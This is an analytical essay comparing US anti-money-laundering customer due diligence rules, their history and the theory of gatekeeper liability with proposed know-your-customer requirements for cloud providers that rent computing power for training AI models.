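# Anti-money-laundering customer due diligence as a model for compute know-your-customer rules

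## Bank secrecy law and the idea of applying it to rented computing power

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and other firms to help detect and prevent the disguising of criminal money. A bank has to identify its customers and the people who own its corporate customers, duties known as know-your-customer (KYC) rules. It also has to watch accounts for activity it cannot explain, report that activity to the government, and open its books to inspectors. In the United States, most AML duties rest on the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 statute that Congress has amended many times. Since 2023, researchers, Microsoft and the US government have proposed similar duties for compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power on which developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

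### Money laundering and the banks

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look legal. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* divides the process into three steps. In placement, the cash enters the financial system. In layering, the launderer moves it through many accounts to confuse anyone trying to trace it. In integration, further transactions bring the money back looking legal.

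Suppose a drug ring holds $180,000 in tens and twenties. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a runner visits 20 branches in a day and deposits $9,000 at each. The banks then wire the total to a country whose secrecy laws keep US officials from seeing the account. Later a company abroad lends the money to a restaurant that the ring owns, in what looks like an ordinary business loan. The deposits and wires follow a method that the Los Angeles Times described in *IRS Believes $10,000-Cash Bank Transactions Will Lead to Mobsters* (1985). An official of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, told the newspaper that a team working this way could launder a million dollars in a day.

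Governments turned to banks because drug dealers needed somewhere to exchange their cash. Street sales produced so many small bills that dealers moved them in suitcases and small trucks, and a bank was the obvious place to turn them into something more portable. A presidential commission of the time put US drug profits at $50 billion to $75 billion a year, with $5 billion to $15 billion of it going overseas. The money was still visible when it reached a bank teller, but once it was in international channels, the commission's director said, finding it was like looking for a needle in millions of haystacks. An FBI specialist told the newspaper that bankers were seldom the main culprits and often did not know that criminals were using them. Governments therefore had to require banks to look for drug money.

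### A law that few banks obeyed

The 1970 Act required banks to identify the people who carried out transactions, keep records, and file a currency transaction report with the government for every cash transaction over $10,000. Travelers and firms had to report large sums of cash crossing the border, and individuals had to report their foreign accounts. *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), by Congress's auditor GAO (then the General Accounting Office), describes the purpose as creating an audit trail that investigators could follow. Money laundering was not yet a federal crime. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, according to FinCEN's timeline.

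The government did little to enforce the Act in its first fifteen years. The Treasury Department was responsible for it but had delegated the daily work to the IRS, the Customs Service and financial regulators, and did not keep track of what they did. Treasury had known since at least 1980 that bank examiners, who inspect a bank's books and controls, were missing serious violations. GAO found that before 1985 Treasury had imposed civil penalties on seven institutions, totaling about $800,000. A lawyer for major banks told the Los Angeles Times that few institutions followed the Act because the government enforced it only in isolated cases. An IRS official disputed this, saying his agency had been enforcing the law for 12 years, though more than half of its roughly 180 convictions dated from 1983 or later.

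The case that changed matters began when Treasury officials compared the cash that had built up at the regional offices of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with the cash that local banks had reported. In 1982 the figures for Massachusetts did not match, and the Justice Department began to investigate the state's banks. On February 7, 1985, the First National Bank of Boston, the largest bank in New England, pleaded guilty to a felony for failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. It paid a $500,000 fine. Its officials said they had misread a five-year-old regulation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*.

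A different set of accounts brought the bank worse publicity. Banks could exempt customers from the reports if their normal business brought in a lot of cash, as a supermarket's does. A branch manager in Boston had put the Angiulo family on the exempt list, though law enforcement officials regarded the family's head as the leader of organized crime in New England. Over four years the bank took in $7.3 million of the family's cash without reporting it. These details came out around the time of a Senate hearing in March 1985, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Senators Assail ‘Abysmal’ Enforcement of U.S. Laws Against Cash-Laundering*. At the hearing, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, conceded that many of his examiners did not know the reporting law well. He said examiners in Massachusetts had ignored warnings of ongoing violations from other Treasury officials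 in 1982, and he could not explain why.

Reporting then rose steeply. Banks and other institutions filed about 59,000 currency reports a month in 1984, 127,000 in April 1985 and 255,000 that December, according to GAO. The monthly figure passed 270,000 in early 1986, according to IRS numbers in the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). Treasury opened civil reviews of 76 institutions during 1985, most of which had volunteered after the news about Boston, and collected $5.1 million in penalties from 11 of them. Individual banks later received larger fines. Crocker National Bank was fined $2.25 million and then Bank of America $4.75 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*.

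Treasury and IRS officials believed that enforcement had directly caused the rise in filings. GAO did not test the claim, and filings had already grown from 121,000 in 1979 to 535,000 in 1984, before the case. But that earlier trend does not easily explain why the monthly count doubled within about two months of the plea, or why dozens of banks turned themselves in. A felony conviction and a Senate hearing seem more likely to have frightened the banks than the $500,000 fine, which was only about 0.04 percent of the sum that went unreported.

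The government was not prepared to process the resulting reports. The IRS had built its processing center in Detroit to handle about 60,000 currency reports a month. The backlog grew from 196,000 reports in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986, when the database available to investigators contained no reports received after the previous October. The center cleared the backlog at the end of May 1986.

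### From filing reports to running a program

Congress made money laundering a federal crime in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. The same law banned structuring, or splitting activity into smaller pieces, such as $9,000 deposits, so that each stays under a reporting threshold. Until then, appeals courts had disagreed about whether structuring was legal. The law also required banks to set up procedures for monitoring their own compliance, an idea that shaped most of what came later.

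In 1990 the Treasury created the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) because financial investigations lacked analysts and resources. FinCEN now writes the AML rules, receives the reports and can impose penalties, while the banking regulators do most of the inspecting. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a securities broker under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

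A 1992 law introduced the suspicious activity report, which a bank must file confidentially when it suspects a crime or cannot explain a transaction. The law also let the Treasury set minimum standards for AML programs. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act with overwhelming support from both parties (Berry, 2026, *The 9/11 attacks marked a sea change in bank regulation*). The Act made AML programs mandatory, added a duty to verify each new customer's identity, and made it a crime to finance terrorism. In 2016 FinCEN added a rule on customer due diligence, the wider duty to identify the customer and its owners, understand what the account is for, and keep monitoring it.

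Congress attempted to overhaul the whole structure of bank secrecy law with the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, enacted on January 1, 2021 as part of a defense bill. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule that would carry out parts of the act, summarizes the changes. The Treasury must publish national priorities for fighting illicit finance, and rule-writers and examiners must take into account that banks should spend more effort on high-risk customers and less on low-risk ones.

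Over the same decades, the duties spread well beyond banks. FinCEN's program rules now cover eleven kinds of business, including casinos, insurance companies and dealers in precious stones. Extending them to another industry would therefore have precedents, although all of these businesses handle money or things easily exchanged for it.

Other countries have similar rules, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). G7 leaders created it at their 1989 summit in Paris to study laundering techniques and set out countermeasures. It published its first 40 recommendations in 1990 and today has 40 members, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. FATF reports that more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations. FATF does not pass laws but pressures countries to comply. Since 2000 it has kept public lists of countries that fall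 short. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, financial institutions move business away from a blacklisted country, and people there who are hurt by this push their government to comply.

### The parts of a bank's AML program

A US bank's AML program has six parts under the regulations in force in August 2026, which the government publishes online in the eCFR.

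- The bank keeps a system of internal controls, meaning the policies and procedures that hold it to the law from day to day.
- Bank staff or an outside party test independently whether the bank complies.
- One or more named people coordinate and monitor compliance.
- The bank trains the employees whose work touches on these duties.
- Through ongoing customer due diligence, the bank builds a risk profile of each customer, monitors for suspicious transactions and keeps its information current, including what it knows of a company's beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it.
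- Under a written customer identification program, the bank collects a new customer's name, address, identification number and (for an individual) date of birth, and verifies who the customer is.

Lawyers call the first four the "four pillars", after the 1992 law, and due diligence the fifth. The pillars are likely to survive the current reforms, but the penalties for neglecting them may soften. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that, under the April 2026 proposal, a bank that has properly set up its program would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. That rule was still a proposal in October. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN also proposed changes to the due diligence rule, according to the FDIC (2026), which insures US bank deposits.

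### Rented computing power

In AI policy, compute means the computational power and infrastructure needed to train and run AI models. A training run is a long calculation that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output fits the training data. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training compute grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and the early 2020s, a figure that Egan and Heim (2023) cite in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

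No single machine can do that much arithmetic in a reasonable time, so developers of the most advanced models spread the work over tens of thousands of specialized chips in a data center, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Many developers rent this computing power because data centers are expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Some AI companies own their data centers or have close partnerships with a hyperscaler, so they are never ordinary customers of a cloud provider.

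Renters usually buy infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw processing, storage and networking on which they run their own software. An IaaS provider knows who pays the bill and how many chip-hours the customer has used (one chip running for one hour), and can estimate total operations from those hours. Heim and colleagues argue that it can probably also learn to tell a large training run from other work. But it cannot check finer details, such as what data went into the training, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Resellers also buy capacity from cloud companies and sell it to customers whom the cloud companies may never meet.

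In 2023, US cloud providers had no duty to verify their customers' identities before giving them advanced AI compute. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called that year for KYC-inspired checks in AI development, and AI researchers made similar suggestions. In October, Egan and Heim, who credit both, developed the idea into a full scheme modeled on banking. A 2024 US government proposal would have required cloud companies to run a "customer identification program," a term taken from banking, for foreign customers.

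### An order for 2,000 chips

A hypothetical case helps test each banking duty in turn. A newly formed company asks to rent 2,000 advanced AI chips from a reseller for six months. The company is owned by a holding company in one country, which is owned by a second holding company in another country. The reseller gets its capacity from a larger cloud provider. If the chips run continuously, the order comes to about 8.8 million chip-hours.

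## When making a private firm the gatekeeper works

The reseller in this example has no part in whatever the customer plans to do with the 2,000 chips, but KYC rules would still make it responsible for finding out who the customer is and might oblige it to refuse the order. Legal scholars call such a firm a gatekeeper. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for the legal responsibility of private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. A standard example is an accountant whose client is committing fraud.

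### Gatekeepers and other ways to prevent harm

Under ordinary liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, and an employer may also have to pay for harm its employees cause at work. A gatekeeper is held responsible for its customers, whom it does not control, and its main power over them is to refuse service. Under licensing, the government makes the decision, for example by requiring a developer to get a permit before training a large model, whereas a gatekeeper has to make the first judgment itself. A law could combine licensing and gatekeeping by forbidding cloud companies to serve unlicensed developers.

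Firms sometimes police each other without any legal duty to do so. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, mentions banks that watch their borrowers for illegal activity because such activity could reduce the value of the collateral. Such a bank has no reason to spend more on watching than it stands to lose. A cloud company likewise has much more reason to check that a customer can pay than to ask whether the customer's model could help someone make a weapon.

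Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers from whistleblowers, who expose misconduct to the authorities. AML rules give banks both jobs by requiring them to screen customers and report suspicious ones to the government.

### Kraakman's conditions

The economic case for gatekeepers starts with the fact that penalties can't deter every offender. In the standard model, a rational offender goes ahead if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction. If a fraud would bring in $1 million and the chance of conviction is 5 percent, only a fine above $20 million would deter it, and an offender with $2 million in assets could never pay that. The government could try to catch more offenders, but detection is expensive. A firm that already does business with the offender may notice the misconduct sooner and at less cost.

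Kraakman argued that gatekeeping is likely to succeed under four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties available in practice do not deter it.
- Private firms have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

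A duty is easier to enforce on a firm that already has some reason to comply. An auditor that misses a fraud may lose other clients because investors stop trusting its work. US law requires employers to confirm the immigration status of the people they hire, but an employer short of workers gains little by turning applicants away. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a law review article, calls the effort to enlist employers a chronic failure and proposes paying or otherwise motivating outsiders, such as informants, to monitor them.

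*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) applies a stricter test to corporate wrongdoing. Gatekeeper liability, combined with the liability of the individuals and companies at fault, has to deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to show. For AI, the obvious alternative is to regulate the few companies that develop the most advanced models.

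### The proposal for compute providers

The argument for compute KYC has four premises, which resemble Kraakman's conditions. A dangerous AI model could do grave harm that the threat of punishment would not prevent. Anyone who wants to train one needs a great deal of computing power and would often have to rent it. The company that rents it out has enough information to recognize such a customer. And the law can make that company act at a tolerable cost.

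Egan and Heim give the fullest version of the proposal. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which they would have set high enough in 2023 to cover a handful of models. Above it, the provider would collect the following information:

- For the company, it would record the name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and governing documents, along with the directors, senior managers and board members.
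- For key staff and all beneficial owners, it would record full names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document.
- For the project, it would get a general description of what the computing power is for and, where relevant, details of any subletting.

The provider would check these details against government registries and then watch for changes, such as orders far larger than the stated project needs. It would also keep records of whom it served or refused, report customers who fit high-risk profiles written by the government, and share information with competitors to catch evasion. Egan and Heim expect the identity details to be easy to get, since companies already have them for their banks. For the order of 2,000 chips, someone would have to name the people behind both holding companies, and the larger cloud provider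 would have reason to ask its reseller who the end customer was.

A new unit in the US Commerce Department would run the scheme with advice from industry and researchers. It could order a provider to cut off a customer, and providers that deliberately broke the rules would face penalties. The United States would first seek matching rules in partner countries and later an intergovernmental body like FATF. Egan and Heim prefer this to a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese customers, partly because it is easier to adjust. A cloud company can limit or end a customer's access at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold abroad.

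Heim and colleagues extended the idea in a 2024 paper that proposed four roles for compute providers. As securers, they would help protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would record who used how much computing power, so that investigators could consult the records after an incident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run was large enough to require a report to the government. As enforcers, they would restrict or deny service to customers who broke the rules. Banks do the last three jobs under AML law. Airlines are another precedent, since they have to verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. The paper's main example was a 2023 executive order that required reports on foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

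### Harms that are not yet crimes

A bank screens for money that comes from crime, and laundering that money is itself a crime. Training a large AI model is generally legal, so there may be no offense for a provider to detect when a customer orders computing power. The harms that worry Egan and Heim, such as automated cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, would come later, when someone misused the model or it behaved in a way its developer had not expected.

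The premise that punishment would not prevent the harm is strongest for customers whom US courts cannot reach, such as a foreign military working through a front company. It also holds to some extent for a small developer whose model could do more damage than the company could pay for. It is much weaker for a large US developer with a known address and billions of dollars in assets, because the government can inspect and fine that developer directly.

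The provider's task is clearer when the law forbids service to particular customers. Egan and Heim recommend requiring companies on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign parties under export restrictions, to get a license before renting computing power above the threshold. When they wrote, US export controls covered the sale of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips over the internet. A US rule issued in 2026 now deals with remote access. Under a rule based on identity, the provider has to find out whether the customer or its owners are on a list. Without such a rule, it would have to judge whether a lawful project might turn out to be dangerous, which is much harder and on which banking offers little guidance.

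### Whether the customer can go elsewhere

A launderer can easily divide money among many bank branches, but a large training run is harder to split up because its chips have to exchange data constantly over fast connections. Developers therefore prefer one large cluster to chips scattered across several data centers. The customer in the example could not simply replace its 2,000 connected chips with 200 from each of ten providers.

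The number of suppliers is also limited, though nobody seems to know it exactly. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with capacities above 10 megawatts, which was enough for a large training run in 2023. US technology companies owned most of them, and only a minority contained chips specialized for AI.

Even so, compute KYC is hard to coordinate across providers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how ready they are, and classed compute KYC as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari considers it straightforward for a single provider, but a customer whom one provider turns away can spread the work over other providers or other countries. Egan and Heim acknowledge that if the United States acted alone, it could drive some customers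 to places with looser rules. Their plan for providers to share information might also conflict with US antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

Kraakman's condition about market alternatives is therefore only partly met. A KYC rule that covered one country's providers would delay a determined customer and raise its costs, but it could stop the customer only if providers elsewhere had similar duties.

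### What the provider can see

A bank sees the amount, date and recipient of every transfer, and the law is concerned with the money itself. A compute provider has billing records and technical signals, such as how the chips are connected, from which software can infer something about the customer's work. Ansari reports that, under cooperative conditions, classifiers trained on data about power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. No one has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

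The customer's stated purpose is also hard to check. Training a model and running a finished one for many users both take a lot of computing power. Some providers sell "confidential computing" services designed to prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. Even a provider that could distinguish training from other work would not know whether the model was for medical research or for weapons.

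Providers would have far fewer customers to examine than banks do, which is a large advantage. A big bank has to find a small number of launderers among millions of account holders. Training GPT-4, one of the most capable models of 2023, cost an estimated $50 million, and few organizations place orders of that size. Egan and Heim note that orders in the tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the order for 2,000 chips would cost about $18 million, so an employee would probably negotiate it in person and could ask about the customer's owners. Compute providers can therefore investigate who a customer is more easily than banks can, although they are less able to see what the customer is doing.

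### Getting providers to act

Egan and Heim expect compliance costs to be low because few customers would be above the threshold and the largest cloud companies have substantial resources. They do not estimate the cost in dollars. Their reasoning is plausible for Microsoft or Google, but less so for a small reseller, which may have no compliance staff and may depend on one or two big orders.

Providers may also be unwilling to refuse customers. Like the employer short of workers, a provider loses revenue when it refuses a customer, while the benefit goes to the public. Some providers also have financial ties to their largest customers, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. Microsoft's support for KYC suggests some goodwill in the industry, but early bank secrecy law shows that firms may do little when the government rarely enforces a duty.

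### Computing power that the rules would miss

An AI company that owns its data centers would never face a cloud provider's checks. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as a compute provider too, so that it could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim are also open to this, although they think it would probably need new authority from the president. But the company would then be reporting on itself, with no independent gatekeeper, and Heim and colleagues turned to compute providers partly because they doubted that AI companies' self-reports were reliable. Direct regulation and outside inspection fit these developers better. Compute KYC is more useful for finding developers who rent their compute and whom the government does not already know about.

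Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download the model without training anything. KYC checks could have identified the developer who trained it, but they give the cloud provider no control over who uses the model after its release. A user may still need to rent chips to run a very large model. However, Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers can compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company is involved.

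Training methods also become more efficient, so the same capability takes less computing power each year. If the computing power needed halved every year, a project that now needs 2,000 chips for six months would need only 250 three years later. Egan and Heim would have the government review the threshold regularly and lower it if necessary. Lowering it keeps such projects within the scheme but also brings in many more customers, most of them harmless. The provider would then lose the advantage of having only a few large customers to examine, and would be more like a bank.

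The newest objection is that a scheme covering only training would miss gains made afterwards. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts, which takes more computing power each time the model runs. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Qwen3-4B, a small open model that performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a technique of this kind. Users can also improve results by adding tools or connecting several copies of a model into a team.

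One objection is that the underlying model still limits what such techniques can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations did use models at or near the frontier, which supports checking whoever trains those models. Goemans and colleagues respond that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best results still require the best models. If both points are true, KYC for large training runs would still cover the most advanced new models, but a shrinking share of the people who could do harm.

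Extending KYC to the running of models would be difficult. Ansari notes that a training customer is usually large, identifiable and committed to a long job, whereas requests to a finished model are small, numerous and often generated by software. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would always take enough computing power to stand out, and they see serious privacy obstacles to inspecting what users do. They find combining several signals more promising. A sudden rise in use, together with an automated warning about dangerous content, might justify a closer look at a customer's records. The customer's verified identity would help the provider interpret the warning, since questions about pathogens are normal from a vaccine laboratory and much harder to explain from an untraceable company.

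## Identifying the customer: the bank rule and the proposed cloud rule

Since 2003, banks have had to check the identity of new customers under a rule that FinCEN and the banking regulators wrote to carry out the USA PATRIOT Act. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud companies copies much of that rule, in places word for word. But the proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers, and it would have covered far more customers than the few large AI developers that Egan and Heim had in mind.

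### The bank rule

Each bank writes its own identification program, suited to its size and type of business. Under the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the program must give the bank reasonable grounds to think it knows who each customer really is. The bank does not have to be certain, and it can put more effort into riskier accounts, such as those opened remotely.

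Under the bank rule, a customer is anyone who opens a new account. The definition excludes regulated banks, government bodies, companies listed on the main US stock exchanges, and existing customers whom the bank reasonably believes it already knows. When a company opens an account, the company is the customer. A separate rule covers its owners, but a bank that cannot verify the company by other means may have to look at the people who control the account.

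Before opening an account, a bank collects a name, a physical address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. For a US person the number is a taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number. A foreigner can give a passport number or the number of another government document with a photograph. If a foreign company has no identification number, the bank must instead request a government document certifying that the company exists.

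The bank has to verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can examine documents, such as a driver's license or a company's certified articles of incorporation. It can also compare the customer's details with a credit bureau's records or a public database, check references with other banks, or obtain a financial statement. The program also has to cover difficult cases, such as a customer who has no current photo identification or never appears in person.

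Suppose a man applies for an account on his phone. The bank finds his name, birth date and Social Security number in a credit bureau's files, but with a different address. It might let him deposit money but not send any until he uploads a recent lease, and it would then record the mismatch and its resolution. For cases where doubts remain, the bank's program should specify when to refuse or close an account and when to file a suspicious activity report. The rule leaves most of these judgments to the bank.

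The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes, and its notes on documents and identity checks for five years after writing them. It must also compare customers with any lists of known or suspected terrorists that the Treasury designates for this purpose. Federal examiners assess compliance using FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a section of the banking regulators' joint manual.

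A bank may rely on another financial institution to carry out any of these steps for a customer they share, but only if that institution has a federal regulator and its own AML program. The institution must also certify to the bank each year that the program is in place and that it will perform those steps.

### Tax numbers from third parties

For two decades, banks had to get the tax number directly from the customer, except for credit cards. The exception existed because people often applied for cards at a store checkout or by telephone, where many were reluctant to give out the full number. On June 27, 2025, the OCC, FDIC and NCUA (2025), which supervise national banks, many state banks and credit unions, issued an order extending the exception to all accounts. The Federal Reserve followed on July 31, according to Orrick's *Fed joins agencies in allowing banks to access tax ID numbers*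 (2025). A bank can now, for example, ask the customer for only the last four digits and get the full nine from a third party (Morrison Foerster, *No Full TIN, No Problem*). It still needs the full number before it opens the account.

The agencies argued that people now open most kinds of account remotely, as they once did only with credit cards. Data breaches had also made customers warier. A banking journal reported in 2023 that the Social Security number was the most exposed personal credential after the name. Because so many criminals already have these numbers, entering one is weak evidence of identity.

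Some commenters objected that banks without third-party verification services would have to start paying for them. Several doubted that the services were reliable, and one bank trade association warned that they were not designed for true fraud prevention or customer verification. The OCC, FDIC and NCUA conceded that fraudsters often opened accounts online with false or stolen details, which could be a reason to collect more information from customers. But they replied that FinCEN's analysis of bank reports did not link the risk of fraud to how a bank had obtained the information. This is weak evidence by itself, since the reports cover only detected fraud. However, FinCEN had also not found a heightened risk from the credit card exception, which banks had used for more than 20 years.

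The Trump administration has also begun to use customer checks in its immigration policy. ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) reports that the Treasury moved in June 2026 to involve banks more deeply in the crackdown. FinCEN's proposal of November 2026 would affirm that banks may ask about the immigration status of a company's owners. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the changes apply only to checks on owners and do not affect the customer identification rule. WilmerHale still advises banks to be careful, because Congress, the states or a later administration may ask whether the information helped immigration enforcement. Cloud customers would have similar reason to wonder how a future government might use identity records that companies collected to catch hackers.

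### What a verified identity proves

A successful check makes it likely that a person or company of that name exists and that the applicant is who they claim to be. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* divides identity checking into three steps. Validation establishes that the identity exists, that only one person claims it, and that the evidence for it is genuine. Verification ties that evidence to the customer, for example by matching a face to the photograph on a license. Authentication comes later, when someone logs in or makes a payment, and checks whether they are the same customer.

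Criminals have ways around each step. They forge documents or combine real and invented details into a "synthetic identity". They recruit a straw man, who presents genuine papers but acts for someone else. They also steal the passwords of legitimate customers who have already passed the checks.

Banks and other firms filed about 3.8 million reports in 2021, and FinCEN classed 1.6 million of them, or 42 percent, as related to identity. These identity-related reports described $212 billion in suspicious activity. FinCEN compared the methods using a larger total of 2.4 million, which could count a report under several types of scheme. Impersonation accounted for 69 percent of that total, compromised credentials for 18 percent and the exploitation of weak verification for 13 percent. About 423,000 entries involved false records, and 222,000 involved identity theft.

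FinCEN's figures show that false and stolen identities are a routine tool of fraud, but not what share of them a bank's checks stop. The 42 percent is not a failure rate for customer identification, because the category includes forged checks and romance scams, in which the criminal may lie to the victim without ever opening an account under a false name. The reports describe suspicions, and the dollar figures include attempted payments and some double counting, but the data leave out every false identity that no one noticed.

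FinCEN also observed that impersonation seemed harder to spot when a bank had no authoritative source, such as government records, to compare with the customer's documents. This would be a particular problem for a cloud company with customers worldwide. The company could check an American's details against a US credit bureau's records, but it might have nothing comparable for a customer in a country with poor or closed records.

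The newly formed company that wants 2,000 chips could open a bank account under its real identity, because it has a genuine certificate of incorporation and an address, both of which the bank could confirm. The identification program would establish that the company exists. The bank would not ordinarily learn from it who is behind the two holding companies, and would learn nothing about what the company plans to train.

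### A rule against hackers

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), invoking emergency powers against foreign hackers who rent American servers. A hacker can rent a server, attack from it, and move to another before investigators obtain the first server's records. Foreign resellers make the problem worse when they do not record who their customers are. Trump directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers.

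Commerce asked for public comments that September and received 21. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, which added duties concerning foreign resellers and the training of large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, published the combined proposal on January 29, 2024, as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

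The proposed identity checks applied no matter how little computing power a customer used, because hackers need very little. The definition of infrastructure as a service included free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks. Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered a few very large projects, whereas the Commerce proposal also applied to a foreign student renting a small server for a personal website.

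One stated purpose of the proposal was to keep records that law enforcement could request. Providers following the rule would sometimes refuse customers, but much of the benefit would come after an attack, when investigators traced a server to a name. The provider's role is therefore closer to keeping an audit trail, as under the 1970 bank law, than to acting as Kraakman's gatekeeper.

### Checking everyone to find the foreigners

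The proposed cloud rule's duties to verify and keep records applied to foreign customers and to companies with a foreign beneficial owner. Because a provider cannot know who is foreign without asking, the proposal also required procedures to determine whether every potential customer and beneficial owner was a US person, and "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be one. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its explanation that providers would collect the minimum information from all prospective customers, but the rule's text required the full list only for foreign ones.

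The term "US person" would cover citizens, permanent residents, entities organized under US law, and anybody located in the United States. A French engineer working in Boston would count as a US person, but an American company with a French owner in Paris would come under the rule. The company ordering 2,000 chips therefore could not avoid the rule simply by incorporating in Delaware. Its provider would have to trace both holding companies to the people behind them, which is much harder than checking a certificate of incorporation.

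Under the Commerce proposal, once a provider had verified that a customer and its owners were all US persons, the rest of the rule would no longer have applied to the account. A foreign hacker who successfully posed as an American would therefore have avoided the remaining requirements, so the people with the most to hide would have had the strongest reason to lie about their nationality. The bank rule does not have this weakness, because a bank must still monitor an account that a criminal opens with a stolen American identity.

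### What Commerce copied and what it changed

The core of the proposal came from banking. Each provider would write a program suited to its size and risks, and the program would have to support a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. Providers could use documents, other methods or both, as banks can. Several details differed:

| Element | Bank rule | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
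| Details collected | Name, address, identification number; date of birth for individuals | Name, address, places of use, payment source, email, telephone, IP addresses; names of a company's owners |
| Time of verification | Within a reasonable time after opening | Before opening, with possible restricted use while checks continue |
| Failed verification | Refuse, restrict or close the account; consider a suspicious activity report | Refuse, restrict, monitor or close the account; offer redress |
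| Government lists | Comparison with designated terrorist lists | No comparison in the identification program |
| Records | Five years | Two years after the account closes or the last access |
| Oversight | Regular examination | Annual certification, with assessments at Commerce's discretion |

Commerce left out national identification numbers because commenters persuaded it that verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. It did not require dates of birth either. Without an identification number or a birth date, a provider would have trouble telling apart two customers with the same common name. The payment details and the log of IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) would partly make up for this, and would probably help investigators more than a birth date would. But a hacker can disguise an IP address and pay with a stolen card.

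The proposal's lack of a list check matters more for AI. The proposal left in place other US law that bars cloud companies from dealing with people under sanctions. But Egan and Heim wanted providers to screen large customers against the Entity List, which a program without a list check would not do. A provider could have correctly verified the identity of a listed Chinese company, filed the record and then rented it the chips.

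The proposed cloud rule was inconsistent about when providers had to verify customers. It required them to verify foreign customers before opening an account, which looks stricter than the bank rule, but it also required them to set terms for using an account while verification continued. Commerce asked for comments on whether to allow this early access. Even a short period of restricted use might be enough for a hacker who needs a server for an afternoon.

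### Resellers

If the reseller in the example were American, the proposal would have treated it as a provider, with the same duties as any other. To save work, it could have adopted its supplier's identification program. Commerce did not know how many resellers there were. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, and got the higher figure by counting every telecommunications reseller in the country.

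Commerce could not regulate foreign resellers so directly, so its proposed rule would make their US providers responsible for them. A US provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program that met the US standard. The provider would have to give Commerce a copy of the program within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that the reseller had not fixed a known problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

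The proposed cloud rule reverses the bank rule's logic on reliance. A bank may rely on another institution's checks because a federal regulator supervises that institution too. A foreign cloud reseller may have no such regulator, so the US provider would have to judge from a distance whether the reseller checks its customers. Commerce's explanation described a foreign reseller as a firm with an account at a US provider. If that reseller sold capacity to a second reseller, the second would have no such account, and the duty to run a customer identification program might not apply to it.

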